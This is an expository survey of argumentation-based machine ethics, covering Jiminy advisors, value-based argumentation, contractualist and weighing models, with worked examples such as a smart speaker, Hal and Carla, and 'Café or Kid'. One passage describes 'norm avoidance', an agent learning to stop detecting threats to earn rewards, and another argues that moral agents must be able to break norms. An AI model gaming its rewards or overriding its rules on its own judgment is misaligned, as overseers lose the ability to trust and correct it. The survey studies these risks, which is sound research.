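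Slavkovik and colleagues propose that machines should be able to report their producers. One of their examples is the consent tool on websites, since studies have found that data collection continues even without consent. A tool with a reporting function would first inform the company. If nothing changed, it would report to an auditor, and ultimately to users and regulators. To prevent what they call "random snitching", they limit this mechanism to wrongdoing by the producer. They treat disclosing users' secrets as a question of exceptions to confidentiality, the kind of question the Jiminy addresses.

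### Letting the stakeholders argue

Stakeholders also lose control over their norms once they hand them over. In A6, the Jiminy uses the manufacturer's definition against the manufacturer's policy. Pardo and colleagues regard this lack of control as a weakness. They propose a *Dialogue Jiminy*, currently a research plan, in which the avatars try to persuade each other and choose their own strategies.

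The plan starts from a small set of moves. An avatar can make a claim, and an opponent can either concede it or ask why. If asked why, the first avatar must give reasons or retract the claim. The opponent can then question those reasons or give reasons for the opposite conclusion. The Dialogue Jiminy would recommend an option once its supporters had convinced all opponents to retract their attacks. Pardo and colleagues want to use large language models to translate the stakeholders' informal norms into rules for the avatars.

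The speaker example illustrates a possible drawback of this control. Suppose the law's avatar claims that the speaker ought to comply with the GDPR, and the manufacturer's avatar asks why. The law's avatar answers that the manufacturer does business in Norway, and the manufacturer's avatar asks why again. The law has no norm that establishes this, so its avatar must retract the claim unless the manufacturer's avatar volunteers its own definition, which would be poor strategy. The original Jiminy finds A6 whether or not A6 suits the manufacturer. A dialogue protocol could require avatars to disclose relevant definitions, but this would remove some of the control that the protocol was meant to provide.

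In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) keeps argumentation-based advisors but uses them to supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. He observes that rule-based designs such as the Jiminy often struggle in large and uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and breaking some rule may be unavoidable. His system still needs explicit norms, which people often have to write by hand. The reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that restore it, are even harder to find, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data.

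Learning also creates a risk that Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. An agent may learn to get around its norms, much as learning agents sometimes collect rewards without doing what their designers intended. Ranking norms could give such an agent another way to do this. If a speaker's users outrank the law whenever there is no threat, and the speaker earns its rewards by pleasing them, it might learn to stop detecting threats.

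## Letting values decide

A Jiminy that cannot reconcile its stakeholders' norms has to determine whose norms take priority. Another approach is to rank the values that the norms serve. For example, a norm against disclosing secrets serves privacy, and a norm that requires a warning serves safety. If norms conflict because they serve different values, a ranking of those values can settle the conflict, even if nobody has ranked the norms themselves.

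Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008), take their view of norms from the British philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare thought wise people reason carefully about a serious moral question and then turn the answer into a principle, so they need less thought in similar cases. On this view, norms are a product of moral reasoning, and a machine that starts from norms misses the reasoning that produced them.

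### Attacks that depend on the audience

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) starts from disputes in which neither side has made a mistake. Some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. They may agree about the effects of both policies and agree that equality and enterprise are both good, and disagree only about which matters more. Following the philosopher Chaim Perelman, Bench-Capon holds that people address arguments to an audience, and that an argument's strength depends on how the audience ranks the values the argument promotes.

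A *value-based argumentation framework* adds three things to Dung's arguments and attacks: a set of values, a function val that gives each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. Argument A *defeats* B *for an audience* if

- A attacks B, and
- the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A).

An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience ranks neither value above the other. Once the failed attacks are removed, Dung's definitions apply as usual, and each audience has its own extensions.

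Bench-Capon gives an example with two values, red and blue. Argument A promotes red, while B and C promote blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C. For an audience that puts red first, A defeats B, so B can't defeat C and the audience accepts A and C. For an audience that puts blue first, A's attack fails and B defeats C, so the audience accepts A and B. Both audiences accept A, but only the first accepts C. Without values, the only extension would contain C, so a sceptical reasoner would accept it. Acceptance by all audiences is therefore a different test from sceptical acceptance, and it identifies the arguments people can agree on while they still disagree about values.

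Values also break many ties. If two arguments attack each other and promote different values, any audience that ranks the two values accepts only one of them. Bench-Capon shows that an audience with a complete ranking has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, provided no cycle of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value. But different audiences can still reach different answers, and a machine that serves them all has to act on one. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines degrees of agreement between agents with different rankings, which a designer could at least use to estimate how much the answer depends on the choice of audience.

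Questions of fact need separate treatment, because nobody should reject a true statement for promoting the wrong value. Bench-Capon gives factual arguments the value "truth" and has every audience rank it highest.

### Hal and Carla

The framework does not specify where the arguments come from. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a template to generate them from the actions available to an agent. Each argument consists of the present situation, a recommended action, the situation the action would lead to, the goal this would achieve and the value the goal serves.

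A negative version recommends an action because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value. An opponent can then draw possible attacks from seventeen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value, or whether another agent will do its part. A machine that uses the template needs a model of what each action leads to and which values each outcome promotes or demotes, but not a list of duties.

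Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the template to a problem from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla, also a diabetic, has some in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. She will need it later, but she has time to replace it if she has money or if Hal compensates her. Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he were too poor to pay, since no one should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal therefore can't be obliged to pay when he is rich.

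The model has two values for each person, life and freedom. A person's freedom suffers when he or she runs out of money. Of the thirteen arguments that Atkinson and Bench-Capon construct, these five carry most of the dispute:

- Hal should take the insulin, or he will die (Hal's life).
- If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, or she will die (Carla's life).
- Hal should take it and compensate her (Carla's life and freedom).
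- Hal should take it and let her buy more (Carla's life, Hal's freedom).
- If only Carla has money, Hal should not take it, or she will have to spend her money (Carla's freedom).

Atkinson and Bench-Capon work out which rankings support taking the insulin and which support paying, and describe five rankings that Hal might have. The table applies their conditions to each ranking. L stands for life and F for freedom, and the subscripts refer to Hal and Carla.

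| Hal's ranking | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: L_H = L_C > F_H = F_C | do not take | take | take and pay | take, paying optional |
| Self-interested: L_H > L_C > F_H > F_C | take | take | take and pay | take, do not pay |
| Selfish: L_H > F_H > L_C > F_C | take | take | take, do not pay | take, do not pay |
| Noble: L_C > L_H > F_C > F_H | do not take | take | take and pay | take and pay |
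| Sacrificial: L_C > F_C > L_H > F_H | do not take | do not take | take only if he pays | take only if he pays |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the neutral ranking the morally correct one, because people who do not know whether they will be Hal or Carla have no reason to favour either. On this ranking, Hal has a duty to pay only if he has money and Carla has none. This weakens Christie's argument, because a poor Hal has no duty to pay when he cannot, and that does not show whether a rich Hal has a duty when his payment would save Carla's life.

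The neutral ranking's verdict looks less secure when neither Hal nor Carla has money. One of them must die, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon say elsewhere in the paper that a fair legislator would be indifferent between the outcomes. Yet under the neutral ranking, Hal should leave the insulin and die, because the argument for sparing Carla attacks the argument for saving Hal but not the other way round. In ASPIC+, an argument for taking the insulin and an argument for not taking it would rebut each other, and with equal values there would be two preferred extensions.

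Hal also has to decide without knowing whether Carla has money. If he has money, he can take the insulin and pay, which is morally acceptable either way. If he has no money, taking the insulin is wrong if Carla is poor, but leaving it is a pointless sacrifice if she is not. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it *excusable* because nobody can expect Hal to value Carla's money above his own life. They use the rankings to grade acts that the neutral ranking does not settle. An act is excusable if it needs the self-interested ranking to justify it, praiseworthy if it needs the noble ranking, and beyond what morality requires if it needs the sacrificial ranking. An act that only the selfish ranking supports is not permissible.

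They then ask which norm a legislator should derive from these cases. A law against taking the insulin without paying would let a poor Hal die even when Carla could easily buy more. A law close to Coleman's view, which permits Hal to take the insulin and obliges him to pay if he can, leads to the best available outcome in every case. It still favours Carla over Hal when both have money, since one of them has to bear the cost and the law assigns it to Hal. A legislator might accept this in order to restrain a selfish Hal.

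In computer simulations where the state supplies insulin to anyone without it, Carla never buys her own, and Hal pays her only if he is noble or sacrificial, because her life is no longer in danger. They rank their values as before but now expect the state to help. An agent that reasons from values therefore needs to predict what others will do, which is harder than looking up a norm.

### When to break a norm

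An agent that can reason about the purpose of a norm can also recognise when following it defeats that purpose. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. Designers can write exceptions, but they cannot foresee every case. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that a moral agent must be able to violate norms, and therefore to work out what to do without them.

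The main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves safety and progress. A car comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another car approaches in the opposite lane. If the first driver stays on the left and stops, she is safe but makes no progress. If she changes lane, she depends on the other driver to stop, and a head-on collision would deprive both of them of safety and progress. Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. A driver who cares more about safety than progress obeys the rule and waits. With the same ranking of values, she breaks the rule if the opposite lane is empty, because changing lane then sacrifices neither value. The ranking also determines how she breaks it, since mounting the pavement is still worse than changing lane.

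The value of this flexibility depends on how well the agent judges the facts. Bollards also stop a driver who wrongly believes that there is an emergency, while an agent that may break any norm for a good reason will sometimes break one because it has the facts wrong.

The agent also needs an acceptable ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions, since judges often have to prefer one value to another, or from fables and parables, which people tell to recommend such preferences. Several rankings may fit the same cases, but Bench-Capon and Modgil do not see this as a serious problem, because requiring all agents to use one ranking would impose the designer's view and some diversity may be useful. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon also let the parties argue about the ranking itself, using the extended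 frameworks with which the dispute over the weather in Hawaii was settled.

A good ranking of values is not enough if people disagree about which values an action promotes. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. The verdict on this refusal depends on how the values are labelled. Bench-Capon and Modgil first describe it as putting the ant's pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which no acceptable ranking allows, and then as putting justice above mercy, which a reasonable ranking might allow. Zurek and Wyner (2022) call the relationship between an argument and its value "opaque" in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated*.

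The ranking can also settle a dispute too early. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a dispute between a bank and a customer over an unauthorised payment. Customer protection ranks highest, the customer's winning arguments all promote it, and the bank has to refund the money even if it met every legal requirement. A reader can see which party the framework favours before considering all the arguments. That is convenient when the law does put customers first, as it may for unauthorised payments, but in a moral dispute it suggests that the real decision was made before the arguments were considered.

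### The smart home with values

In the marijuana case, Liao and colleagues attach values to the norms and use them to choose between the two preferred extensions. Each argument collects the values of its norms:

| Argument | Conclusion | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A (parents) | do not alert the police | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B (the law) | alert the police | health, legality |
| C (manufacturer) | do not alert the police | good to consumers, privacy |

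The values, ranked from highest to lowest, are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health. The program first ignores the values and computes the extensions {B, E} and {A, C, E}, where E is the factual argument that the smoking is recreational. It then compares the sets of values behind the two extensions.

The democratic comparison here favours the extension containing the highest value. It selects {B, E}, the only extension that contains legality, so the house calls the police. The elitist comparison is based on the lowest value in each extension. Both extensions contain health, the lowest value of all, so neither outranks the other and the conflict remains unresolved.

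The tie depends on a value that both sides share. If the comparison ignored shared values, as one version of weakest link ignores shared norms, only legality would remain on one side and four lower values on the other, and the house would call the police under either comparison.

The result changes if the values decide which attacks succeed, as they do for Bench-Capon, while the comparison stays elitist. C's lowest value, good to consumers, ranks higher than B's lowest, health. B's attack on C therefore fails, C defeats B, and the only preferred extension is {A, C, E}, so the house does not call the police. The same ranking of six values can thus lead the house to call the police, not call them, or reach no decision, depending on how the program applies it.

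The elitist comparison seems unsuitable for values. It is reasonable to judge an argument by its weakest rule, because a weak rule makes the conclusion less secure, but an additional value is an additional benefit. B loses to C only because calling the police would promote health as well as legality. If it promoted only legality, B would win. The democratic comparison avoids this problem, but it lets the highest value outrank any collection of lower ones. With legality at the top, the family's autonomy and privacy could never win against an argument from the law.

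### Values that limit what people will argue

So far, the parties have built all their arguments first and compared values afterwards. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), Wallner, Wyner and Zurek apply values earlier, to the premises and rules each person is willing to use. Their example is an argument for killing half of humanity to avoid overpopulation. Someone can accept that everything in it is true and still refuse to treat it as a legitimate argument.

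In this system, each person gives a statement a weight for each value and sets a minimum weight, called a limit, for each value. A statement passes the person's filter if none of its weights is below its limit. Suppose a person sets limits of 1 and 3 for two values and gives a statement a weight of 2 for each. The statement fails because its weight for the second value is too low, and a higher weight for the first would not change that. If a person is indifferent about a value, the statement passes on that value.

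If a statement fails, the program removes it from the person's ordinary premises, discards the defeasible rules that use it, and adds its negation as a new premise. Axioms and strict rules stay the same for everyone. Each person therefore has their own set of arguments and their own grounded extension, and the group accepts the arguments that are in every extension.

Adding the negation lets a person argue against a statement that offends her values, but it is risky because it also turns her moral objection into a claim that the statement is false. If "the client is a threat" is an ordinary premise and she filters it out, her grounded extension will contain "the client is not a threat". Ranking facts above duties was meant to prevent this wishful thinking. A designer can avoid it by making the facts axioms, which the filter does not remove.

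People can accept the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Wallner and colleagues give an abstract example, which the secret cigarette can illustrate. Suppose two household members must decide whether the assistant should keep the secret. Both agree that it should not if the partner has a right to know. One argues that the partner has no such right because smoking is the smoker's own business. The other rejects that reason on principle and argues instead that there is no such right because the news would only cause distress. The first person rejects this reason as patronising. The argument that the assistant should keep the secret is the only one they both accept.

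Wallner and colleagues prove that a set of shared arguments is always conflict-free but need not be admissible. The household's shared set contains "keep the secret" but no argument that counters the partner's claim to a right to know. If an assistant acts on this set, everyone accepts its decision, but they do not share a justification for it.

### Objections that no one could reasonably reject

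Marcos-Vidal and colleagues borrow the weights and limits but reject the use of shared arguments as too cautious for moral decisions. They imagine an autonomous car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for the car to swerve, and the owner has a weak reason against it. If each person's extension supports their own side, the two extensions may have no verdict in common, and the program cannot decide an easy case. They think the program should compare the two reasons directly instead.

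For the comparison, they turn to the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An action is permissible, on his account, if one can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon restricts the reasons that people may use to reject a principle:

- A reason must be *personal*, so it concerns the interests of people whom the action affects.
- It must be *individual*, so nobody may appeal to total welfare.
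- It must be *generic*, so it appeals to what anyone in that position would have reason to object to.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues create a separate reason for each combination of person, value and relevant statement. They keep a reason if its weight reaches that person's limit for that value. Failing on one value removes only that reason, whereas in Wallner and colleagues' system it removes the whole statement. All the remaining reasons become ordinary premises in a single ASPIC+ system. Each argument for or against the action normally uses one of them, and the argument's last rule takes on that reason's weight. The program then compares arguments by the last-link principle.

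In the case of the secret cigarette, every limit is 2. The relevant statement is that the information is sensitive, and it has these weights:

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason is excluded because its weight is only 1. The other three reasons remain, but the smoker's autonomy reason supports no argument, because the rule about making informed choices applies only to the person who would receive the information. The smoker's privacy, with a weight of 3, outweighs the partner's autonomy, with a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

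Now suppose the partner's autonomy also has a weight of 3, so that the two arguments defeat each other. The grounded extension still contains the facts, the reasons and the intermediate conclusion that the smoker has a privacy concern, but it contains neither "disclose" nor "do not disclose". An assistant that does nothing without a verdict will therefore keep the secret, which favours the smoker. On Scanlon's theory, if neither person's objection is stronger, perhaps both options are permissible, or perhaps the household needs a fairer principle than either. The grounded extension does not show whether one of these possibilities holds or the conflict is simply undecided.

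Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by misstating their weights. For example, the partner could break the tie by claiming a weight of 4, and the assistant would then disclose the secret. Setting a maximum weight would not solve the problem, because both people could claim the maximum and every serious conflict would then end in a tie. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from the context. This makes it harder for the smoker or the partner to cheat, but it lets the designer decide whose objection is stronger.

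They also acknowledge that the link between an argument's strength and reasonable rejection remains informal. Finding that a weight of 3 exceeds a weight of 2 does not show that the partner would be unreasonable to reject a principle of secrecy. The weights make this harder to establish because they express how strongly each person thinks a value is at stake. An unusually secretive smoker would have a stronger objection than a relaxed one, even though Scanlon's generic reasons are supposed to be the same for anyone in the smoker's position. Weights for typical positions, such as "owner of a health secret", would be closer to his theory and harder to manipulate, but someone would still have to justify the numbers.

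The list of values matters as much as the weights. The program does not discover new values, so if nobody has included health, the partner cannot object to breathing second-hand smoke. Since contractualism does not let people add their reasons together, the smoker's 3 would outweigh a 2 from each of ten housemates.

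## Weighing reasons instead of ranking them

If the assistant could add reasons together, the ten housemates' reasons would have a combined weight of 20 and outweigh the smoker's 3. Many philosophers think of moral decisions in roughly this way. On their view, a reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, its *weight* is how strongly it counts, and what one ought to do depends on how the weights balance.

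A ranking of norms doesn't capture how reasons add up. ASPIC+ compares one argument with another, so if a high-ranking norm forbids disclosure, three low-ranking norms in favour of it lose just as one would. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), a proposal written with health care in mind, requires weights to be *Archimedean*, which means that enough small weights together exceed any large one. It allows that some principles in other fields might need infinite weight, which nothing could outweigh.

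Weighing also differs from ranking in that an outweighed reason keeps its weight and can still change the outcome when another reason is added on the same side.

### Why one weight is not enough

On the simplest scale, an action is required if the reasons for it are heavier than the reasons against it, forbidden if they are lighter, and optional if the two sides balance. A case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, known as "Café or Kid", causes trouble for this scale. A child is inside a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns (Save), stand and watch (Bystander), or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café (Café). Three judgments seem plausible:

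- If the only alternative is to suffer severe burns, you may stand and watch.
- If you could be keeping your promise, you may not just stand and watch.
- You may break the promise to save the child.

Suppose each option has one total weight. The first judgment makes Bystander at least as heavy as Save, and the second makes Café heavier than Bystander. Café is therefore heavier than Save, so you are not permitted to save the child, which contradicts the third judgment.

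In *The Weight of Reasons*, Chris Tucker (2025) distinguishes two kinds of weight a reason can have. *Justifying weight* tends to make an option permissible, and *requiring weight* tends to make its alternatives impermissible. Avoiding burns has only justifying weight, so it can make it permissible to decline the rescue but does not make the rescue wrong. Reasons of self-interest are typically like this, while altruistic reasons often have both kinds of weight, with more justifying than requiring. Tucker notes in *Weighing Reasons Against* (2022) that anyone who weighs reasons on a single scale assumes that every reason has the two kinds in the same proportion.

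A rival repair keeps one weight per reason but adds a new relation between weights. Ruth Chang suggested that two things can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Tucker argues in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that the single-weight view leads to two paradoxes and that parity resolves only one of them.

### Options as arguments

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, turn Tucker's theory into an argumentation framework whose arguments are the options themselves. In their model, a reason is a fact that favours one option over a particular alternative, so the same fact can count in one comparison and not in another. For two options x and y, let J(x, y) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for x over y, and R(x, y) their total requiring weight. Then:

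- x is *permissible relative to* y if J(x, y) ≥ R(y, x).
- x *defeats* y if R(x, y) > J(y, x), so that y is not permissible relative to x.
- x is *permissible* if it is permissible relative to every alternative, so that nothing defeats it.

Like Dung, Yu and colleagues call the second relation "attack". Tucker compares the procedure to a tournament in which every option plays every other option and only unbeaten options are permissible.

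With the numbers from Tucker's book, the tournament for "Café or Kid" looks like this:

| Comparison | First option (J, R) | Second option (J, R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café and Bystander | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | Café defeats Bystander |
| Café and Save | 525, 25 | 100, 100 | no defeat |
| Save and Bystander | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | no defeat |

The promise contributes 25 of each kind of weight, the child's life 100 of each kind, and avoiding burns 500 of justifying weight. Avoiding burns counts in favor of Café and Bystander when each is compared with Save, but not when they are compared with each other, since neither involves burns. The text of Yu and colleagues' paper gives Café a justifying weight of 0 against Bystander, but their table gives 25. The figures above follow the table, because 525 is the sum of 500 and 25. Either value leads to the same outcome, since Bystander has no requiring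 weight for Café to overcome.

The only defeat is Café's defeat of Bystander, so all three judgments hold. Café and Save are both permissible, which means you may keep your promise or save the child, but you may not stand and watch.

Suppose the burns would be milder, with a justifying weight of 80. Bystander's 80 now falls short of the 100 that Save requires, so Save defeats it. Café has 80 + 25 = 105 and remains permissible. Neither the burns nor the promise alone is enough to excuse you from the rescue, but together they are. A ranking cannot produce this kind of result. The result is also hard to accept, because a promise to meet for coffee decides whether you may leave a child to die. A defender of the model could say that such a promise loses its justifying weight when a life is at stake. The promise would then have different weights in different comparisons.

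### When the comparisons fit together

Pairwise contests can go round in a circle. If x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x, no option is permissible. Two options can also defeat each other, when each requires more than the other can justify. Yu and colleagues study two conditions that help to exclude such results:

- *Reason independence:* the reasons for an option are the same whatever the alternative.
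- *Weight independence:* a reason has the same two weights in every comparison in which it appears.

Three more conditions concern facts that favour several options. Under *ground independence*, a fact that favours both options is excluded from the comparison between them. *Local unique ground* requires that no fact favours both options within one comparison, and *global unique ground* requires that no fact ever favours more than one option. The global condition implies ground independence, which implies the local condition. If reason independence holds, all three are equivalent.

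The first equivalence theorem needs none of these conditions. An option is permissible if and only if it belongs to the *initial extension*, the set of all arguments that nothing defeats. This set can be smaller than the grounded extension. For example, if x defeats y, y defeats z and there are no other defeats, then x defends z, so z is in the grounded extension but not the initial one. In Tucker's tournament, z is impermissible because it lost to y, even though y lost to x.

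The other theorems assume reason and weight independence, and that all reasons are of one type, for example all balanced. Defeat is then transitive, so x would defeat z directly, and the initial extension is the grounded one. If all reasons are balanced, or all have more justifying than requiring weight, two options never defeat each other. A finite framework then has exactly one complete extension, which is non-empty and also initial, grounded, preferred and stable, so at least one option is always permissible. If all reasons have more requiring than justifying weight, any two options conflict. Each preferred extension then contains a single option and is also stable.

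"Café or Kid" does not meet these assumptions. Avoiding burns is a reason for Café against Save but not against Bystander, and it has only justifying weight, while the reason to save the child is balanced. The extensions still coincide because the framework contains only one defeat. The case does satisfy ground independence, since avoiding burns is left out of a comparison when it favours both options. Yu and colleagues say this condition may merit further analysis, and theorems based on it would cover their main example.

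### Choosing among permissible options

When a machine has two permissible options, Yu and colleagues propose that it choose the one with the larger margin, where x's margin over y is J(x, y) − R(y, x).

In their example, a judge must award custody of a child. The child's closer bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Both options are permissible. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

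If one parent also asks for shared custody, the parents' ability to cooperate favours it with a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 4. The bond counts against it with weights of 5 and 3, and the schools with weights of 5 and 2. Shared custody loses to both alternatives because its justifying weight of 1 is below their requiring weights of 3 and 2. Yu and colleagues present these weights as an illustration, not as a description of a real judgment.

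They do not apply the margin rule to "Café or Kid", where it gives a troubling answer. Café's margin over Save is 525 − 100 = 425, and Save's margin over Café is 100 − 25 = 75, so a machine that follows the rule goes to the café. A large margin means that an option is safely permissible, but this is a poor guide to the best permissible option. Heroic acts will tend to lose under this rule because the sacrifice that makes them heroic adds justifying weight to the alternatives.

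### Putting the weights on facts

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) attaches weights to the facts of a case and leaves the ethical principles unweighted. It builds on assumption-based argumentation, a framework with fewer parts than ASPIC+. All rules in this framework are strict, and only *assumptions* can be attacked. Each assumption has a contrary, and an argument for that contrary attacks every argument that uses the assumption. In ASPIC+ terms, arguments can undermine each other but cannot rebut or undercut. The basic version has no ranking. To allow exceptions to a rule, a designer has to add an assumption to the rule's conditions.

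In their main case, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses to take it. The two assumptions are that the robot respects autonomy and that it acts beneficently. The rules amount to this:

- If there is a health risk and the robot acts beneficently, it gives the medication.
- If the patient refuses and the robot respects autonomy, it does not give the medication.
- Giving medication to a patient who refuses is contrary to respecting autonomy.
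- Withholding it when there is a health risk is contrary to acting beneficently.

Without weights, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. If the patient does not refuse, a single extension contains both principles and the robot gives the medication.

Baldi and colleagues then give the health risk a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. An attack takes the smallest weight among the facts behind the attacking argument. Both attacks depend on both facts, so each weighs 7. The user can set an *inconsistency budget*, and the program may ignore attacks whose weight stays within it. With a budget of 7, it can ignore both attacks and accept both principles, but it then concludes both that the robot gives the medication and that it does not. To get a recommendation, Baldi and colleagues compare the weights behind the two actions, 7 for giving the medication and 9 for withholding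 it. They conclude that the robot should, by a slight margin, respect the refusal, but they let a human operator overrule this recommendation.

A budget can also help where there is no extension at all. In an abstract example, a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. This cycle has no stable extension. With a budget of 3 for the sum of ignored weights, the program can ignore the first two attacks, which leaves {b, c} as a stable extension. (The paper prints {a, b}, but nothing in that set attacks c.)

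In the patient's case, the program does not add weights together. It gives an argument the smallest weight within it and a set of ignored attacks the largest of their weights, so ignoring both attacks counts as 7, not 14. A second, independent danger with a weight of 7 would not strengthen the case for medication. These settings resemble the weakest-link principle more than a scale, although the general definition allows other ways of combining weights. Baldi and colleagues leave a comparison with ASPIC+ to future work.

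Baldi and colleagues avoid weighting the principles in advance because they want the context to guide the decision. But comparing a risk of 7 with a refusal of 9 treats beneficence and autonomy as equally important. The result also depends heavily on the risk figure, which comes from a separate program that rates the patient's condition. In the example that introduces this program, a patient with 90 per cent severity and an 80 per cent reduction in mental capacity receives a risk of 95 per cent. The patient in the worked case has the same two ratings, but Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 70 per cent. With a risk of 95 per cent, the recommendation would be to give the medication.

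### Learning the weights from cases

A designer can also estimate weights from cases whose right answers are known. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) use a model in which each reason has a single weight and the program permits the option with the highest total. Other facts can change these weights. *Amplifiers* increase the weight of a reason, *attenuators* reduce it, and undercutters set it to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of a coerced promise, where the coercion may not be a reason to do anything but prevents the promise from being a reason.

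In Alcaraz and colleagues' example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise (weight 2) and your pleasure (2) favour eating the cake. Your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier today, which counts against rewarding her (3). Eating wins 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts that reason, and your niece turns out to regret the theft, which takes 2 off the reason against her. Giving her the cake now wins 4 to 2. Either change alone would have produced a tie.

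To test whether a program can recover such weights, Alcaraz and colleagues generated random networks of reasons and modifiers, assigned weights to them, and computed the permissible options in 500 cases with five options each. They then gave 200 of the cases, without the weights, to a genetic algorithm. It started with ten candidate sets of weights. In each of 100 rounds, it favoured and recombined the sets that got the most cases right and changed some values at random.

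On the other 300 cases, the learned weights gave the right answer about 90 per cent of the time with 50 considerations and more than 80 per cent with 100. Average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when each training case had a 40 per cent chance of having a random answer.

Most of this accuracy comes from information the program was given about which facts count for or against which options. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, the program still got between 62 and 73 per cent of the cases right, depending on the formula for combining modifiers. They say good weights add 30 to 40 percentage points, but the figures in their tables imply a gain of 22 to 28.

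The right answers for all 500 cases came from the same kind of formula that the program was fitting, not from people, so the high scores do not show whether human moral judgments follow such a formula. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that ethicists could describe real cases, and they say the framework is not yet ready for use.

### Adding up different people's reasons

Contractualists reject adding up the weights of reasons that belong to different people. The table compares the two methods in the case of the secret cigarette, where the smoker's reason has a weight of 3 and the reason of each housemate who wants to know has a weight of 2.

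| Housemates who want to know | Comparing the strongest single objections | Adding the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 against 2: keep the secret | 3 against 2: keep the secret |
| Two | 3 against 2: keep the secret | 3 against 4: disclose it |

The second housemate reverses the verdict only if the assistant adds the two housemates' claims together. A contractualist will say that nothing relevant has changed, because neither housemate has as much to lose as the smoker. The assistant can justify its silence to each housemate by pointing to the smoker's stronger objection. If it discloses the secret, the only justification it can give the smoker is that more people are on the other side.

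The objection gets stronger as the numbers grow. If a life has a weight of 1,000 and a mild headache a weight of 1, then preventing 1,001 headaches outweighs saving a life. With any Archimedean weights, some number of headaches will outweigh a life. Giving a life infinite weight prevents this, but then five lives weigh no more than one, because the sum of infinite weights is still infinite.

Comparing individual objections also has trouble when a rescuer can save either one person or five others. All six have equally strong objections to being left behind, so the comparison ends in a tie. Adding the objections together favours the five, as most people would. A contractualist could use numbers to break ties, but the numbers would stop mattering if the one person had even slightly more to lose than each of the five.

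As a middle course, a designer could add up each person's reasons and compare the totals person by person. If the partner had a health reason with a weight of 2 as well as the autonomy reason, the partner's total of 4 would outweigh the smoker's 3, but two housemates with 2 each would still lose. In Yu and colleagues' model, each reason would need an extra label to record whose interest is involved, since a reason there consists only of a fact and two options.

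Adding can go wrong even within one person's reasons. The partner's interest in making informed choices overlaps with an interest in not being deceived, so adding their weights, 2 and 2, counts much of the same concern twice. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends addition but lets a reason's weight depend on context, so the second of two overlapping reasons can weigh less when the first is present. The weights can still be added, but the designer has to determine how much each reason weighs when the others are present.

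### Where the numbers come from

A critic can ask why avoiding burns should weigh 500 rather than 50. Fogal and Risberg (2023), in *The weight of reasons*, hold that the weight of a reason is how much support it provides. This explains what a weight is but doesn't give a designer a way to measure it.

One reply is that the exact numbers often do not matter. In "Café or Kid", let b be the justifying weight of avoiding burns, and let p and s be the weights of the promise and the child's life. Café and Save are the only permissible options whenever p > 0, b + p ≥ s and s ≥ p. With Tucker's other numbers, any b of at least 75 gives this result. The custody case is more sensitive to the numbers, since shared custody would also be permissible if the parents' ability to cooperate had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 1.

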